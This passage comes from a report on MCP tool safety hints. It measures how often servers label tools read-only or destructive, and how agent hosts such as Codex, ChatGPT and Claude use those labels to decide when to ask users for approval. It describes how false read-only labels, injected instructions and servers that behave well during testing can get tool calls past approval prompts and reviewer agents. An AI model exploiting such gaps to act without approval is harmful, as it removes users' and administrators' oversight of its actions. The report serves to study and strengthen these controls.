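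The 81% figure for Android requires the most caution. Google doesn't require developers to declare data that stays on the phone, but Arkalakis and colleagues count an undeclared function call as a mismatch even if they never saw the data leave. They also reject some of Google's exemptions as loopholes, such as the one for data the user has agreed to share. Some developers in the 81% may therefore have followed Google's rules. The 44% figure for shared data is more reliable because it is based on observed traffic, but it includes transfers that Google exempts and misses data that apps had encrypted or disguised.

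Even if half of the reported mismatches were artifacts, at least a fifth of the tested apps would still have a wrong declaration. The errors also persisted between March and June 2023, as 81 Android apps corrected all their discrepancies but 72 previously accurate apps introduced some.

Honest developers can make many of these mistakes, because apps usually contain other companies' code, for example to measure usage or display advertisements, and the developer has to declare what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 of these companies' guides to filling in Apple's labels and found 14 of them wrong, incomplete or vague. The analytics company Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't mention location. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of discrepancies to other companies' code and 41% to the apps' own code. They also tested 99 of Google's apps, and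 47 didn't match their entries in Google's store.

Developers and auditors also disagree about what label categories mean. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for 119 developers and got ten replies. Five argued that their labels already covered the data in question, and four disputed how the researchers had classified it. One developer had filed a device identifier under "Usage Data", although Apple requires a separate entry for it. Similar disagreements about "destructive" and "open world" would show up as errors in an audit of tool hints.

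Auditors can examine far more apps by comparing documents than by running programs, but the evidence is weaker. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found that the privacy label and the privacy policy conflicted for 53% of 7,770 popular Android games. A conflict shows that at least one of the two is wrong or incomplete, but not which. The labels covered 36% of the possible uses of sensitive data found in the games' code, and the policies covered 67%, although some of that code may never run.

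Developers also sometimes declare too much. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compares the code of 20 apps with their labels, and uses Signal as its example of under-reporting and Instagram of over-reporting. But most of the 1,785 violations in the Vision Pro audit were omissions. The developer had not mentioned the data in 63% of them, and had explicitly denied collecting it in the other 37%.

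That split matters for tool hints because MCP's defaults make an omission harmless in a host that follows them, so the closest equivalent of a dangerous hint is the explicit denial. Those denials came from 64 of the 324 Vision Pro apps, or about 20%. This suggests that explicit statements can be wrong often enough to matter, but it isn't an estimate for MCP, where a tool's developer has four yes-or-no questions to answer instead of a long list of data types.

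The same audit allows a comparison between disclosure and enforcement. The Vision Pro has cameras and sensors that track the wearer's eyes, hands and surroundings, and its operating system keeps most of the raw data away from apps or requires the user's authorization. Xiong and colleagues saw no app send raw sensor data, although 54 of the 374 apps whose code they examined declared an intention to use such sensors. Developers failed to disclose 61% of the privacy-related data flows that the system did not block. The absence of raw sensor data is what one would expect from enforcement, but it isn't proof, because the audit's automated mouse might not have reached every feature that uses the sensors.

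### What the platforms changed

In 2020, Android 11 added one-time permissions, which let a user give an app access to the location, camera or microphone for a single session. The system can also withdraw permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. These measures partly answer the objection to asking only on first use, because an old approval no longer lasts indefinitely.

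Apple responded to doubts about labels by requiring privacy manifests, which its reviewers can check with software. Only 84 of the 324 Vision Pro apps had one. Developers had filled in the section on restricted system functions in all 84 manifests, but had declared collected data in only 30. Twenty-three apps sent data to known tracking companies even though their developers had declared no tracking. Collecting machine-readable statements evidently doesn't make them accurate. Apple reproduced the researchers' findings after they reported them, which suggests that it could run such tests itself.

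Outside review also had limited success. Google lets developers pay for an independent security review and display the result. In September 2023, nine of the 27 reviewed apps in the sample still had discrepancies. That is well below the rate for all apps, but developers who pay for a review are probably more careful to begin with, and Google warns that the review may not verify the label.

When Google introduced its privacy labels, it also removed the list of permissions from its store pages. The store had generated that list automatically from each app's manifest, so Google was replacing a list of enforced limits with the developer's own account. It restored the list after developers objected. Apple's App Privacy Report, the subject of *A Big Step Forward?* (2025), goes further by showing users what their apps have done.

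In 2020, Google announced Manifest V3, a new manifest format for Chrome extensions, to improve security, privacy and performance. Among other changes, it forbids extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, so that the package Google reviews contains the code that runs. In *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024), researchers converted known malicious extensions to the new format, tested them, and report that 290 (56%) could function with one additional declaration in the manifest. These extensions might not pass Google's review or do all their former damage, but the result suggests that the new format alone won't stop many malicious developers, who can request the permissions they need and then misuse them.

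### What carries over to agents

A host can likewise use the developer's own hints to set a ceiling on what a server can do. If every tool on a local server is marked read-only, the host could run that server in a sandbox without write access and give it a read-only credential. A falsely labeled tool would then fail when it tried to write, giving its developer the same reason to correct the label as an Android developer has to add a forgotten permission.

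Checking hints against code should also work for tool servers. A server is an ordinary program, so an analyzer like Stowaway could look for functions that write or delete data in tools labeled read-only. Experience with privacy labels suggests that outside code deserves particular attention, since a server's developer may not know everything that a library or another company's service does. For remote servers, a directory could call each tool on a test account and compare the account before and after. That test would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could make the server behave well during testing.

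"Always allow" buttons have the same weakness as permission requests on first use, because they apply one decision to later situations that may differ. A user who approves `search_mail` while looking for a train ticket may not want an agent to search the same mailbox overnight for something else. Hosts could make such approvals expire, as Android now does with app permissions.

The analysis of unneeded permissions transfers less well to agents. Stowaway could estimate the maximum set of permissions an Android app would need because its developer had written every call into the code. In an agent, the model chooses the calls during the conversation, and a later request may need a tool that the current one doesn't. The host's code therefore doesn't show which of 40 connected tools are unnecessary. The user's request is better evidence. A host could offer the model only the tools that seem relevant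 to that request, but it might leave out one that the task turns out to need.

An agent's next action is also harder to predict from its permissions than an app's. An app with permission to read the location does so at points its developer chose, and researchers can run it and observe a pattern. An agent's use of a tool depends on what the user asks and what the model reads, so a hundred tests would give some idea of how the agent usually behaves but wouldn't establish a limit on what it could do.

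Phones also keep apps separate. *Apples and Oranges* notes that if each app holds only the permissions it needs, an attacker who wants all the privileges on a device would have to compromise several apps. An agent lacks that protection because one model can use the tools of every connected server, and a single injected instruction may be enough to combine them.

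## Measurements of hints on published servers

Several studies from 2026 count the hints on published MCP servers. The share of tools with any hints ranged from one in six to three in four, depending on which servers were studied. Much less research has checked whether the hints are true. No published study appears to have compared a representative set of hints with what the tools do and reported the errors in both directions. The nearest evidence comes from a study of destructive tools and another of tool descriptions.

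### Tools that change things

A false "read-only" label is most dangerous on a tool that can change something, so the risk depends partly on how much agents use such tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and used a language model to sort them into groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

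Action tools made up 36% of the collection, but their share of use, measured by downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard public sources of JavaScript and Python packages, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine search tools and one deletion tool, a download adds nine uses of perception tools and one of an action tool, even if the agent uses only the deletion tool.

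These figures leave out companies' self-hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat apps. Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. There is also very little data for the early months, since downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The shift toward action tools is large enough that it's probably real, but 65% shouldn't be read as the share of tool calls that change something.

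Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to label because a tool that clicks on web pages has the same hints whether it opens a news story or confirms a purchase. Stein also found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### How many tools have hints

The largest count covers remote servers, which run on their operators' machines. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on July 27, 2026, and requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote servers in it. About half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four.

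However, one publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45% of these tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the other tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four. These lower figures better reflect what a typical developer does.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers that run on the user's own computer at random from the registry's NPM packages and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, of which 41.2% had hints. The same test on a small set of well-known servers found hints on 58.5% of tools, so studies of hand-picked servers probably overstate how common hints are.

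Popularity alone doesn't seem to ensure that a server's tools are annotated. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports annotations on 325 of the 1,856 tools collected from 100 servers that ranked high in GitHub stars.

| Count | Servers | Tools | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 remote servers that answered | 98,291 | 74.0% |
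| The same, without Pipeworx | 3,564 | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar | 195 local servers from a random draw | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Trofimov and Novikov give a separate figure only for `destructiveHint`, which developers had set on 65.8% of tools. Since 61.7% of tools had all four hints and 74.0% had at least one, the share for each of the other three hints must lie between those two figures. Without Pipeworx, the share for `destructiveHint` falls to about 38%, and the share for each of the others is between 30% and 53%.

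The biggest collection of tools doesn't include their hints. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code, but stored only the server's name, each tool's name, description, signature and return value, and a link to each repository. Someone could use those links to go back for the hints.

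### What the labels declare

Many of the hints in the registry give a host no information. On 52.8% of all tools, `destructiveHint` appears next to `readOnlyHint: true`, where it has no meaning. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were labeled destructive. By subtraction, developers labeled another 9.8%, or about 9,600 tools, as able to write but not destroy. Those labels and the read-only ones most need checking, because a host may rely on them to skip a prompt.

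One combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% when Pipeworx is excluded. This implies that about 35,000 Pipeworx tools have identical labels, apparently from a template. The template may well be right, since a publisher of search tools would choose these values. But if it's wrong for some tools, the error could affect thousands of them.

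Other developers put more thought into their hints. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination of hints. In Afsar's random sample, 72 servers had hints on every tool, 122 had no hints, and none had hints on only some tools. Developers seem to decide once for the whole server whether to add hints, rather than forgetting them on individual tools.

### How often the hints are right

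An error's cost depends on its direction. For `readOnlyHint`, and a host that follows MCP's defaults, the possibilities look like this:

| | Labeled read-only | Labeled as writing | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The tool only reads** | Correct | Unneeded prompts | Unneeded prompts |
| **The tool can write** | The host may skip a prompt it needed | Correct | The host asks anyway |

The best evidence on the dangerous error comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They used a program to search 1,000 repositories from the official registry for tools that looked destructive. Two language models then reviewed the code behind 366 of these tools, and a third settled disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

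Two people checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure whether 56 of them were destructive, and they agreed with the models on 51 of those. The models called the other five destructive, but the two people considered their actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless.

Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step in the server, with a wide margin of error (43% to 88%). Another 20% have the label but no confirmation step. A host that follows the defaults would still ask for approval before running the unlabeled tools.

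Falsely reassuring labels are rarer. Of the destructive tools that the program identified, 5.4% were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no effective confirmation step. But the program missed most destructive tools, and including an estimate for those raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

Some of these labels are correct under MCP's schema. For example, the researchers count sending a message as destructive, but the schema allows `destructiveHint: false` on `send_mail`. The study doesn't separate such cases from tools that falsely claim to be read-only, so its figures estimate how often a label would let a risky tool through, not how often developers get the label wrong.

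These rates are still higher than the 2% error rate assumed in the earlier example about when to prompt. If the other numbers in that example stay the same and no developers are dishonest, skipping the prompt for a labeled tool would still be justified at 5.4%. At 10.6%, about one labeled call in 4,700 would do harm, and prompting would be slightly better than skipping it. This comparison is rough because the example concerns harmful calls, while the study counted tools.

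There is less evidence on the opposite error. If hosts skipped prompts only for tools with a reassuring label, users would still have to approve about 82% of the tools that the program picked out but that turned out to be harmless. The program chose tools partly for their alarming names or destructive labels, so the rate for harmless tools in general is probably lower. Yao and colleagues don't report how many harmless tools wrongly had `destructiveHint: true`.

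### Descriptions that don't match the code

More researchers have checked servers' written tool descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built a program that uses a language model to compare a tool's name, arguments and description with its code. It flagged 1,907 (9.9%) of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers as inconsistent.

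They then checked 400 results by hand, half of them flagged and half not. They found eight consistent tools among the 200 flagged and five inconsistent ones among the 200 unflagged. Even that low miss rate matters, because the program had cleared about 15,000 tools and so probably missed nearly 400 inconsistent ones. Correcting for both errors raises the estimated rate of inconsistency from 11% to about 13% of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description.

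Most of these cases have little to do with safety labels. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the tool could do. About a quarter of the flagged cases, or 2.8% of the tools with a usable description, involved side effects the developer hadn't mentioned. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded it to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before placing an order on a currency exchange, but its code placed the order without asking.

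Hints could have a lower error rate than descriptions because they are simpler, or a higher one because a wrong description may make the model pick the wrong tool, which someone is likely to notice.

### A clear label and a debatable one

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how much the difficulty varies. In *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a developer describes `delete_zone`, a tool that deletes a zone from an app. It has `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. The first two values are plainly right, and the third is reasonable if the zones exist only inside the app.

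*Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App* concerns a tool that produces a checkout link, in an app that OpenAI had rejected twice. Someone replied that the tool should be labeled read-only because it neither creates nor changes data. But if the payment company's system stores a new checkout session for every link, the tool does modify something, and `readOnlyHint: true` is incorrect under the schema. Yet creating a link doesn't charge anyone, and most users would probably not want an approval prompt for it. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about how to label this tool, and their disagreement would count as an error in an accuracy study.

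### Why developers add hints

Developers mostly fill in only what they have to. In Shi, Fu and colleagues' sample of popular servers, every tool had a name, a description and a list of arguments, but no optional field appeared on more than 18% of tools. The Python software kit can take a description from a comment in the code, but someone has to decide what the tool does before adding a hint. The Pipeworx figures suggest how much a shared template can change the totals once someone has made that decision.

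The directories run by Anthropic and OpenAI give developers a stronger reason, because a server without hints can't get in.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A title, and `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` as applicable | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, each set to true or false |
| Stated reason for rejection | Missing annotations, 30% of rejections | Incorrect or missing labels, "a common cause" |

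The 30% figure comes from an undated help page on which Anthropic calls missing annotations the top issue. The page does not give the number of submissions or the period covered, and the figure does not measure labels that are present but wrong. OpenAI publishes no percentage.

OpenAI appears to compare hints with tools' behavior at least sometimes. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a notice that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior", with a request to justify each one. According to *MCP submission blocked*, developers also can't continue past the submission form until all three hints have a value, though this doesn't ensure that they choose the values carefully.

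By default, Anthropic scans a server automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers run a functional test of each tool only if Anthropic selects the server for "Verified" review. The criteria don't explain how the automatic scan would detect a false hint. Developers have a reason to choose the read-only label in doubtful cases like the checkout link, since Claude can then run the tool without asking each time.

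Whether updating a record is destructive is disputed. Anthropic takes the cautious view and wants `destructiveHint: true` on tools that "modify or delete data". Its *Software Directory Policy* excludes software that transfers money, so some of the riskiest tools never reach this review.

### How to measure accuracy

A study that settled the question would start with a random sample of servers, both local and remote, and test only a few tools from each, because errors are concentrated in a small share of servers. In the study of descriptions, 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. A sample with thousands of tools from one publisher would mostly measure that publisher's template. About 460 read-only tools from different servers would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points.

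To establish what each tool does, the researchers would need to run it as well as read its code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a small test in which automated code analysis detected the risky capabilities of two Python servers but missed those of seven JavaScript servers. Running the servers in a sandbox revealed the risky capabilities of all nine. Running a tool can miss behavior that appears only with certain arguments, so people would also need to read the code wherever the results look doubtful.

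For remote servers, the researchers could compare test accounts before and after each call, as a directory might, but they would miss a tool that copies the user's data on the operator's machine.

Researchers would also have to fix the definitions in advance, ideally scoring each tool once by the schema's wording and once by whether a user would want to be asked before it runs. `send_mail` with `destructiveHint: false` would pass the first test and fail the second. The results should list false read-only labels separately from false claims of being non-destructive, and include harmless tools that have alarming labels or no labels. They should also weight errors by how often agents call each tool. Download counts don't measure this, so a company that runs a host would have to share its call records.

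## What host documentation and source code show

A wrong hint does harm only if a host acts on it, and MCP lets each host's developers decide whether it does. Some developers publish their code and others document their rules, so outsiders can check what they decided. The rules differ widely, and several changed during 2026.

### How many applications ask before a call

Majeed and colleagues looked for approval steps in 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. To find the applications, they ran 46 GitHub searches, the last on June 11, 2026, for either phrases such as "MCP Host" or code that MCP clients typically contain. After removing duplicates, very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, they had 6,994 candidates.

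Most of these were servers, software kits, documentation or unrelated projects, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5, sort them. They first tested it on 68 projects they had sorted by hand. GPT-5 recognized 19 of the 21 applications and didn't mistake anything else for one.

The researchers then read 50 of the applications to define three kinds of control, and used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to classify the whole set by these controls. They gave it up to 20 files from each application, chosen partly by words such as "approval" and "permission". They checked its labels for 30 applications by hand and found that 96.5% were right.

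| Control | What counted | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records of connections, tool calls or errors | 90.8% |
| Allow list | A check that can reject a server or tool according to the user's settings | 77.2% |
| Blocking approval | A step that holds each call until the user allows or refuses it | 37.2% |

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was logging and an allow list without an approval step. Another 32.3% had all three controls. A further 20.0% had neither an allow list nor an approval step, so the model's request was enough to run any tool on a connected server. That group includes the 3.5% of applications that didn't keep a log.

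Majeed and colleagues did not record whether an application reads hints, so one that asks for approval before every call counts the same as one that skips the prompt for tools labeled read-only. Their definition of logging required it to be on by default, but their definition of approval didn't mention defaults. The 37.2% may therefore include applications that ask only if the user turns prompts on.

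The figure could also be too low. The researchers analyzed code without running it and told the model to count an approval step only if the code clearly showed one. In a large project, the approval dialog might be in a file the model never received. Even people found the classification difficult. When two of the researchers labeled 29 applications separately, they agreed 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the question.

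Some of these applications may not need an approval prompt. Of the applications, 68.7% were assistants for end users, while 21.6% were tools for developers who build or test AI systems. The study gives no separate approval rate for assistants, but even if every approval step it found was in an assistant, only about 54% of assistants would have one.

These figures weight every application equally, whether it has ten stars or tens of thousands. The sample also leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude's apps, so the share of users who see a prompt could be much higher or lower than 37%. For closed products, the best public evidence is usually the company's documentation.

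### One decision in Codex, from label to prompt

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is open source, so its rules are easier to follow in detail. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an approval mode called "writes" that OpenAI added on July 7, 2026. Users can choose it for all connected apps or only for some.

Suppose a user has chosen this mode for the mail server from the earlier examples. The server's developer has set `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false` on `search_mail`, and both hints to false on `send_mail`. The user types "find the plumber's invoice and send it to my landlord".

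1. The model picks `search_mail`. Codex looks up the mode for the mail app, which is "writes".
2. Codex checks whether `destructiveHint` is true. It isn't, so the check continues.
3. Codex checks whether `readOnlyHint` is true. It is, so the search runs without a prompt.
4. The model reads the results and picks `send_mail`. Again `destructiveHint` is false, but this time `readOnlyHint` is false too, so Codex holds the call and asks for approval.
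5. If the user agrees, Codex sends the email. This mode has no option to remember the answer, so a second email leads to a second prompt.

Codex would also ask if `send_mail` had no labels. But if the developer had falsely labeled it read-only and non-destructive, Codex would send the email at step 3 without asking. Codex follows these same steps whoever runs the server. A user who doubts a developer has to choose a stricter mode for that app, such as "prompt", in which Codex asks before every call.

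Requests for approval don't always reach a person. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, users can send them to a second AI agent for review. This reviewer looks for signs of data theft, destructive actions, lasting damage to security, and attempts to find passwords or keys. It refuses critical-risk actions and approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review fails or takes too long, the call doesn't run. Users can also turn off approval prompts altogether. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable automatic review or full access in the settings before that option appears in the permissions menu.

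Codex's rule for tool calls used to be looser. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, a change to its code from earlier in 2026, contains the function that decided whether a call needed approval. The original version asked only if `readOnlyHint` was explicitly false and either `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint` was explicitly true. OpenAI changed it so that `destructiveHint: true` was enough by itself. Applying all three rules to the same tools gives these results:

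| Tool and labels | Original function | After the change | "Writes" mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail`, read-only and non-destructive | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `create_draft`, additive and closed-world | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| `send_mail`, additive and open-world | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_mail` with only `destructiveHint: true` | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_mail` with no labels | Runs | Runs | Asks |
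| A tool labeled both read-only and destructive | Runs | Asks | Asks |

Both versions of the function treated a missing hint as a reason not to require approval, which is the reverse of MCP's defaults. A developer who forgot to label a deletion tool therefore exempted it from this check. The original version would also have let Codex run a deletion tool labeled `destructiveHint: true` without a prompt if the tool lacked an explicit `readOnlyHint: false`. Anthropic's directory accepts deletion tools labeled that way, so even a careful developer could have left the second hint out.

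"Writes" mode closes this gap, but not every user has chosen it. "Auto" mode prompts for approval only when a tool's hints suggest a risk. Vaughan is inconsistent about how it treats unlabeled tools. In his comparison of the modes, they run without a prompt, but he also writes that Codex treats them as destructive. Anyone who relies on "auto" should test it with an unlabeled tool.

Codex can also block tools by their hints. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a setting, `destructive_enabled = false`, that makes any tool labeled destructive unavailable in a given app. A similar setting covers open-world tools. But Vaughan notes that the first setting doesn't block a tool that writes if its developer has marked it read-only.

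Since May 2026, Codex has also used `readOnlyHint` to decide which tools can run at the same time, according to *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Previously, a user had to allow this for a whole server. A tool wrongly marked read-only can therefore do harm even if the user would have approved every call, because two tools might change the same record at once.

### What the other hosts do

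As of June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* tells developers who connect their own servers that write actions need confirmation by default, and that ChatGPT counts a tool as a write action unless it has `readOnlyHint: true`. The user can have ChatGPT remember an answer for one tool within the current conversation, until the page is refreshed. The user can also view the full arguments of a call before approving it.

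By October, the rule was less predictable. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, whether ChatGPT asks for approval depends on the app's permissions, the context of the action and its potential impact. ChatGPT may also block some especially risky actions instead of asking. If ChatGPT evaluates the action as well as the label, a read-only label may no longer be enough to avoid a prompt, whether it is true or false. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, an undated forum thread, developers complain that ChatGPT asked for approval of harmless searches and showed a "write" badge although they had set `readOnlyHint` to true. They don't establish whether this was a bug or a deliberate change.

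OpenAI also defines two of the hints differently from the MCP schema. *Define tools*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, defines a destructive tool as one with effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, and an open-world tool as one that can affect public or external systems. By these definitions, `send_mail` is destructive and `search_mail` isn't open-world. The schema supports labeling `send_mail` non-destructive and `search_mail` open-world. OpenAI's definition of "destructive" is probably closer to what users care about, but the same page refers developers to the schema for the canonical definitions. A server can send only one value for each hint, and different hosts may interpret that value differently.

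Anthropic tells developers who submit servers to its directory that the hints "determine auto-permissions in Claude". As of December 2026, Claude's settings group a connector's tools into types such as read-only and write/delete. The choices for each group or tool are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set these for everyone, and members can't override them, so a company can let Claude search email but not send it.

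Hartherz's *Claude*, an August 2026 note on setting up read-only connectors, warns that tools set to "Needs approval" can run without asking in auto mode. Someone who wants to rule out an action should therefore choose "Blocked". A separate option makes Claude always ask before using a particular tool.

Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel and other tools one at a time. Vaughan describes how, in its auto mode, a second model assesses the risk of an action without relying only on the tool's label. This makes a false label less useful to an attacker, but the safety of the call then depends on the second model's judgment.

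VS Code with GitHub Copilot runs tools labeled read-only without asking and shows a dialog for the rest, much like ChatGPT's developer mode. It also has the option Nuri found for reviewing results from open-world tools.

In one of goose's modes, the model decides how to treat unlabeled tools, so a developer who honestly labels a tool as able to write may cause more approval prompts than one who omits the label.

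There is less evidence about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to Vaughan, its plan mode writes proposed changes to a file that the user can review before the agent makes them, but users can't filter an extension's tools by their hints. He bases this on other people's product comparisons, not on Google's code.

The table summarizes these rules. The trust column covers only whether the host considers the server's identity when it uses a hint.

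| Host | What the hints change | If the hint is missing | Does trust in the server matter? | What the user can change | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex ("writes" mode) | `destructiveHint: true` causes a prompt; otherwise `readOnlyHint: true` skips it | Asks | Only if the user sets a mode for each app | The mode, the reviewer, or whether to have prompts at all | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT (developer mode) | `readOnlyHint: true` skips the default prompt | Counts as a write | No | Remember an answer for one conversation | June 2026; context also matters since October |
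| Claude | Read-only tools can run without a prompt each time | The directory rejects the server | Only through settings for each connector | Allow, ask or block, unless an owner has decided | December 2026 |
| Claude Code | `readOnlyHint: true` lets calls run in parallel | Runs calls one at a time | No | Approval rules and auto mode | March to April 2026 |
| VS Code with Copilot | `readOnlyHint: true` skips the prompt; `openWorldHint: true` offers a review of results | Asks, but offers no review | No | Whether to review the results | March and October 2026 |
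| Gemini CLI | No filter based on hints | No effect on filtering | No | The approval mode | April 2026 |
| Goose (one mode) | `readOnlyHint: false` causes a prompt | The model decides | No | The mode | October 2026 |

### Trust and visible labels since March 2026

In March 2026, the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. That still seems broadly true. None of the rules in the table requires a host to vet a server's developer before using the server's `readOnlyHint`. Using the hint without vetting the developer is consistent with MCP's rule on untrusted hints only if the host's developers regard every connected server as trusted.

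Users and administrators have more ways to make the distinction themselves. They can choose a mode for each app in Codex and a permission for each tool in Claude. By default, Anthropic's managed Claude agents require approval before using any tool from an MCP server, including tools the server adds later, but developers can exempt servers they trust. The agents' built-in tools run without approval by default, so Anthropic does treat outside servers as a separate risk here.

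When someone adds a server to ChatGPT, they have to tick a box to confirm that they understand the risk. This still relies on the user's decision to trust the server at installation. Company workspaces have a stronger control. OpenAI freezes the list of tools and arguments that an administrator approved, and changes don't take effect until an administrator reviews them. New tools start switched off, so a server can't quietly add one to an existing approval. If the live server no longer matches the frozen copy, calls may fail, and ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator.

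An add-on for the website system TYPO3 does not use hints to decide whether a tool needs approval. It stores `readOnlyHint` only for display, because "a remote server must not be able to influence its own authorisation". The add-on's developers also chose not to assume the worst about every tool, since the system would then have stopped at every call. Instead, the operator decides for each server whether its tools need approval. This protects against false labels, but if one tool on a server justifies a prompt, the operator has to accept prompts for that server's harmless searches too.

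The maintainers also wrote in March that no client let users filter tools by their hints or showed hints in approval prompts. The statement about filters was out of date by April, when Vaughan described Codex's settings for blocking destructive and open-world tools. Claude's permission groups now serve a similar purpose.

ChatGPT is at least a partial exception to the statement about prompts. In March, its developer mode was already marking tools as READ or WRITE according to `readOnlyHint`, and the developers in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored* saw a "write" badge in the details of tool calls that needed approval. Such a badge shows only one of the four hints, and it could mislead users who mistake the server developer's label for ChatGPT's own assessment.

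The maintainers think hosts have been slow to use hints partly because MCP's users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents think confirmations slow them down and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels than MCP has. But a sandbox doesn't cover remote tools, so developers who dislike confirmations still need narrow credentials for those tools.

### GitHub's read-only mode

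GitHub's MCP server can filter its own tools. In read-only mode, it offers the model only the tools that read data. The maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that about 17% of users had enabled this mode, and called it the closest thing in production to a filter based on hints.

The mode avoids two problems with hints in hosts. GitHub's developers filter their own tools, so they don't have to trust an outsider's labels. The mode also works in any host, because the write tools never appear in the list and the model therefore can't pick them.

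Demand for this kind of limit is hard to judge from the 17% figure. The maintainers don't give the number of users or the period, and they don't distinguish people who chose read-only mode from those whose employer set it for them. Many of the other 83% presumably want an agent to open issues or change code, which the mode prevents, and some may not know it exists. But the figure does show that a sizable minority will give up write access if a server makes that easy.

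### Approval before a file leaves the host

Hosts don't need a server's hints to know that they are about to send it a file. Delimarsky and St. Charles (2026), in *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP*, present a draft extension that puts an approval at this point. Their example is a user who wants to save a 41-megabyte PDF to a cloud folder:

1. The server marks one of the tool's arguments as a file. The client fills in that argument, so the model doesn't have to handle the contents.
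2. Before sending anything, the host gets the user's approval.
3. The client calls the tool with the file's name, type and size.
4. The server checks whether the user may write to the folder and has enough space. If not, it returns an error, and the file stays where it is.
5. Otherwise the server asks for the upload, and the client sends the file directly to storage.

A small file can be sent in the call at step 3, but the approval still comes first. The host can show the user which file will be sent and which server will receive it, and it knows both without relying on the server's description.

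If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether to send the file. A permissive policy could let an agent working overnight upload documents without anyone approving each one. Companies may want to limit this in advance. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps file transfers with connectors off until an owner enables them, with separate switches for uploads and downloads.

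When Delimarsky and St. Charles described the extension on November 10, 2026, it was still experimental and had no reference implementation, though they expected to finalize it before the end of the year. The approval applies only to arguments that a server's developer has marked as files. A grammar checker could take a document as ordinary text, and the model could paste a whole contract into the call. The developer could truthfully label that tool read-only, because checking grammar changes nothing. A host that skips prompts for read-only tools would then send the contract without asking the user.

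## Experiments and usage records on approval prompts

A host's rules determine when a prompt appears, but not whether the person reading it decides well. Without a prompt, every harmful call goes through, so a reviewer who stops even a few does some good. How much good depends on how many they stop and how many harmless calls they refuse. Experiments can measure both because the researchers know which requests are harmful, whereas companies' usage records show only what people clicked.

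### One dangerous command among many routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

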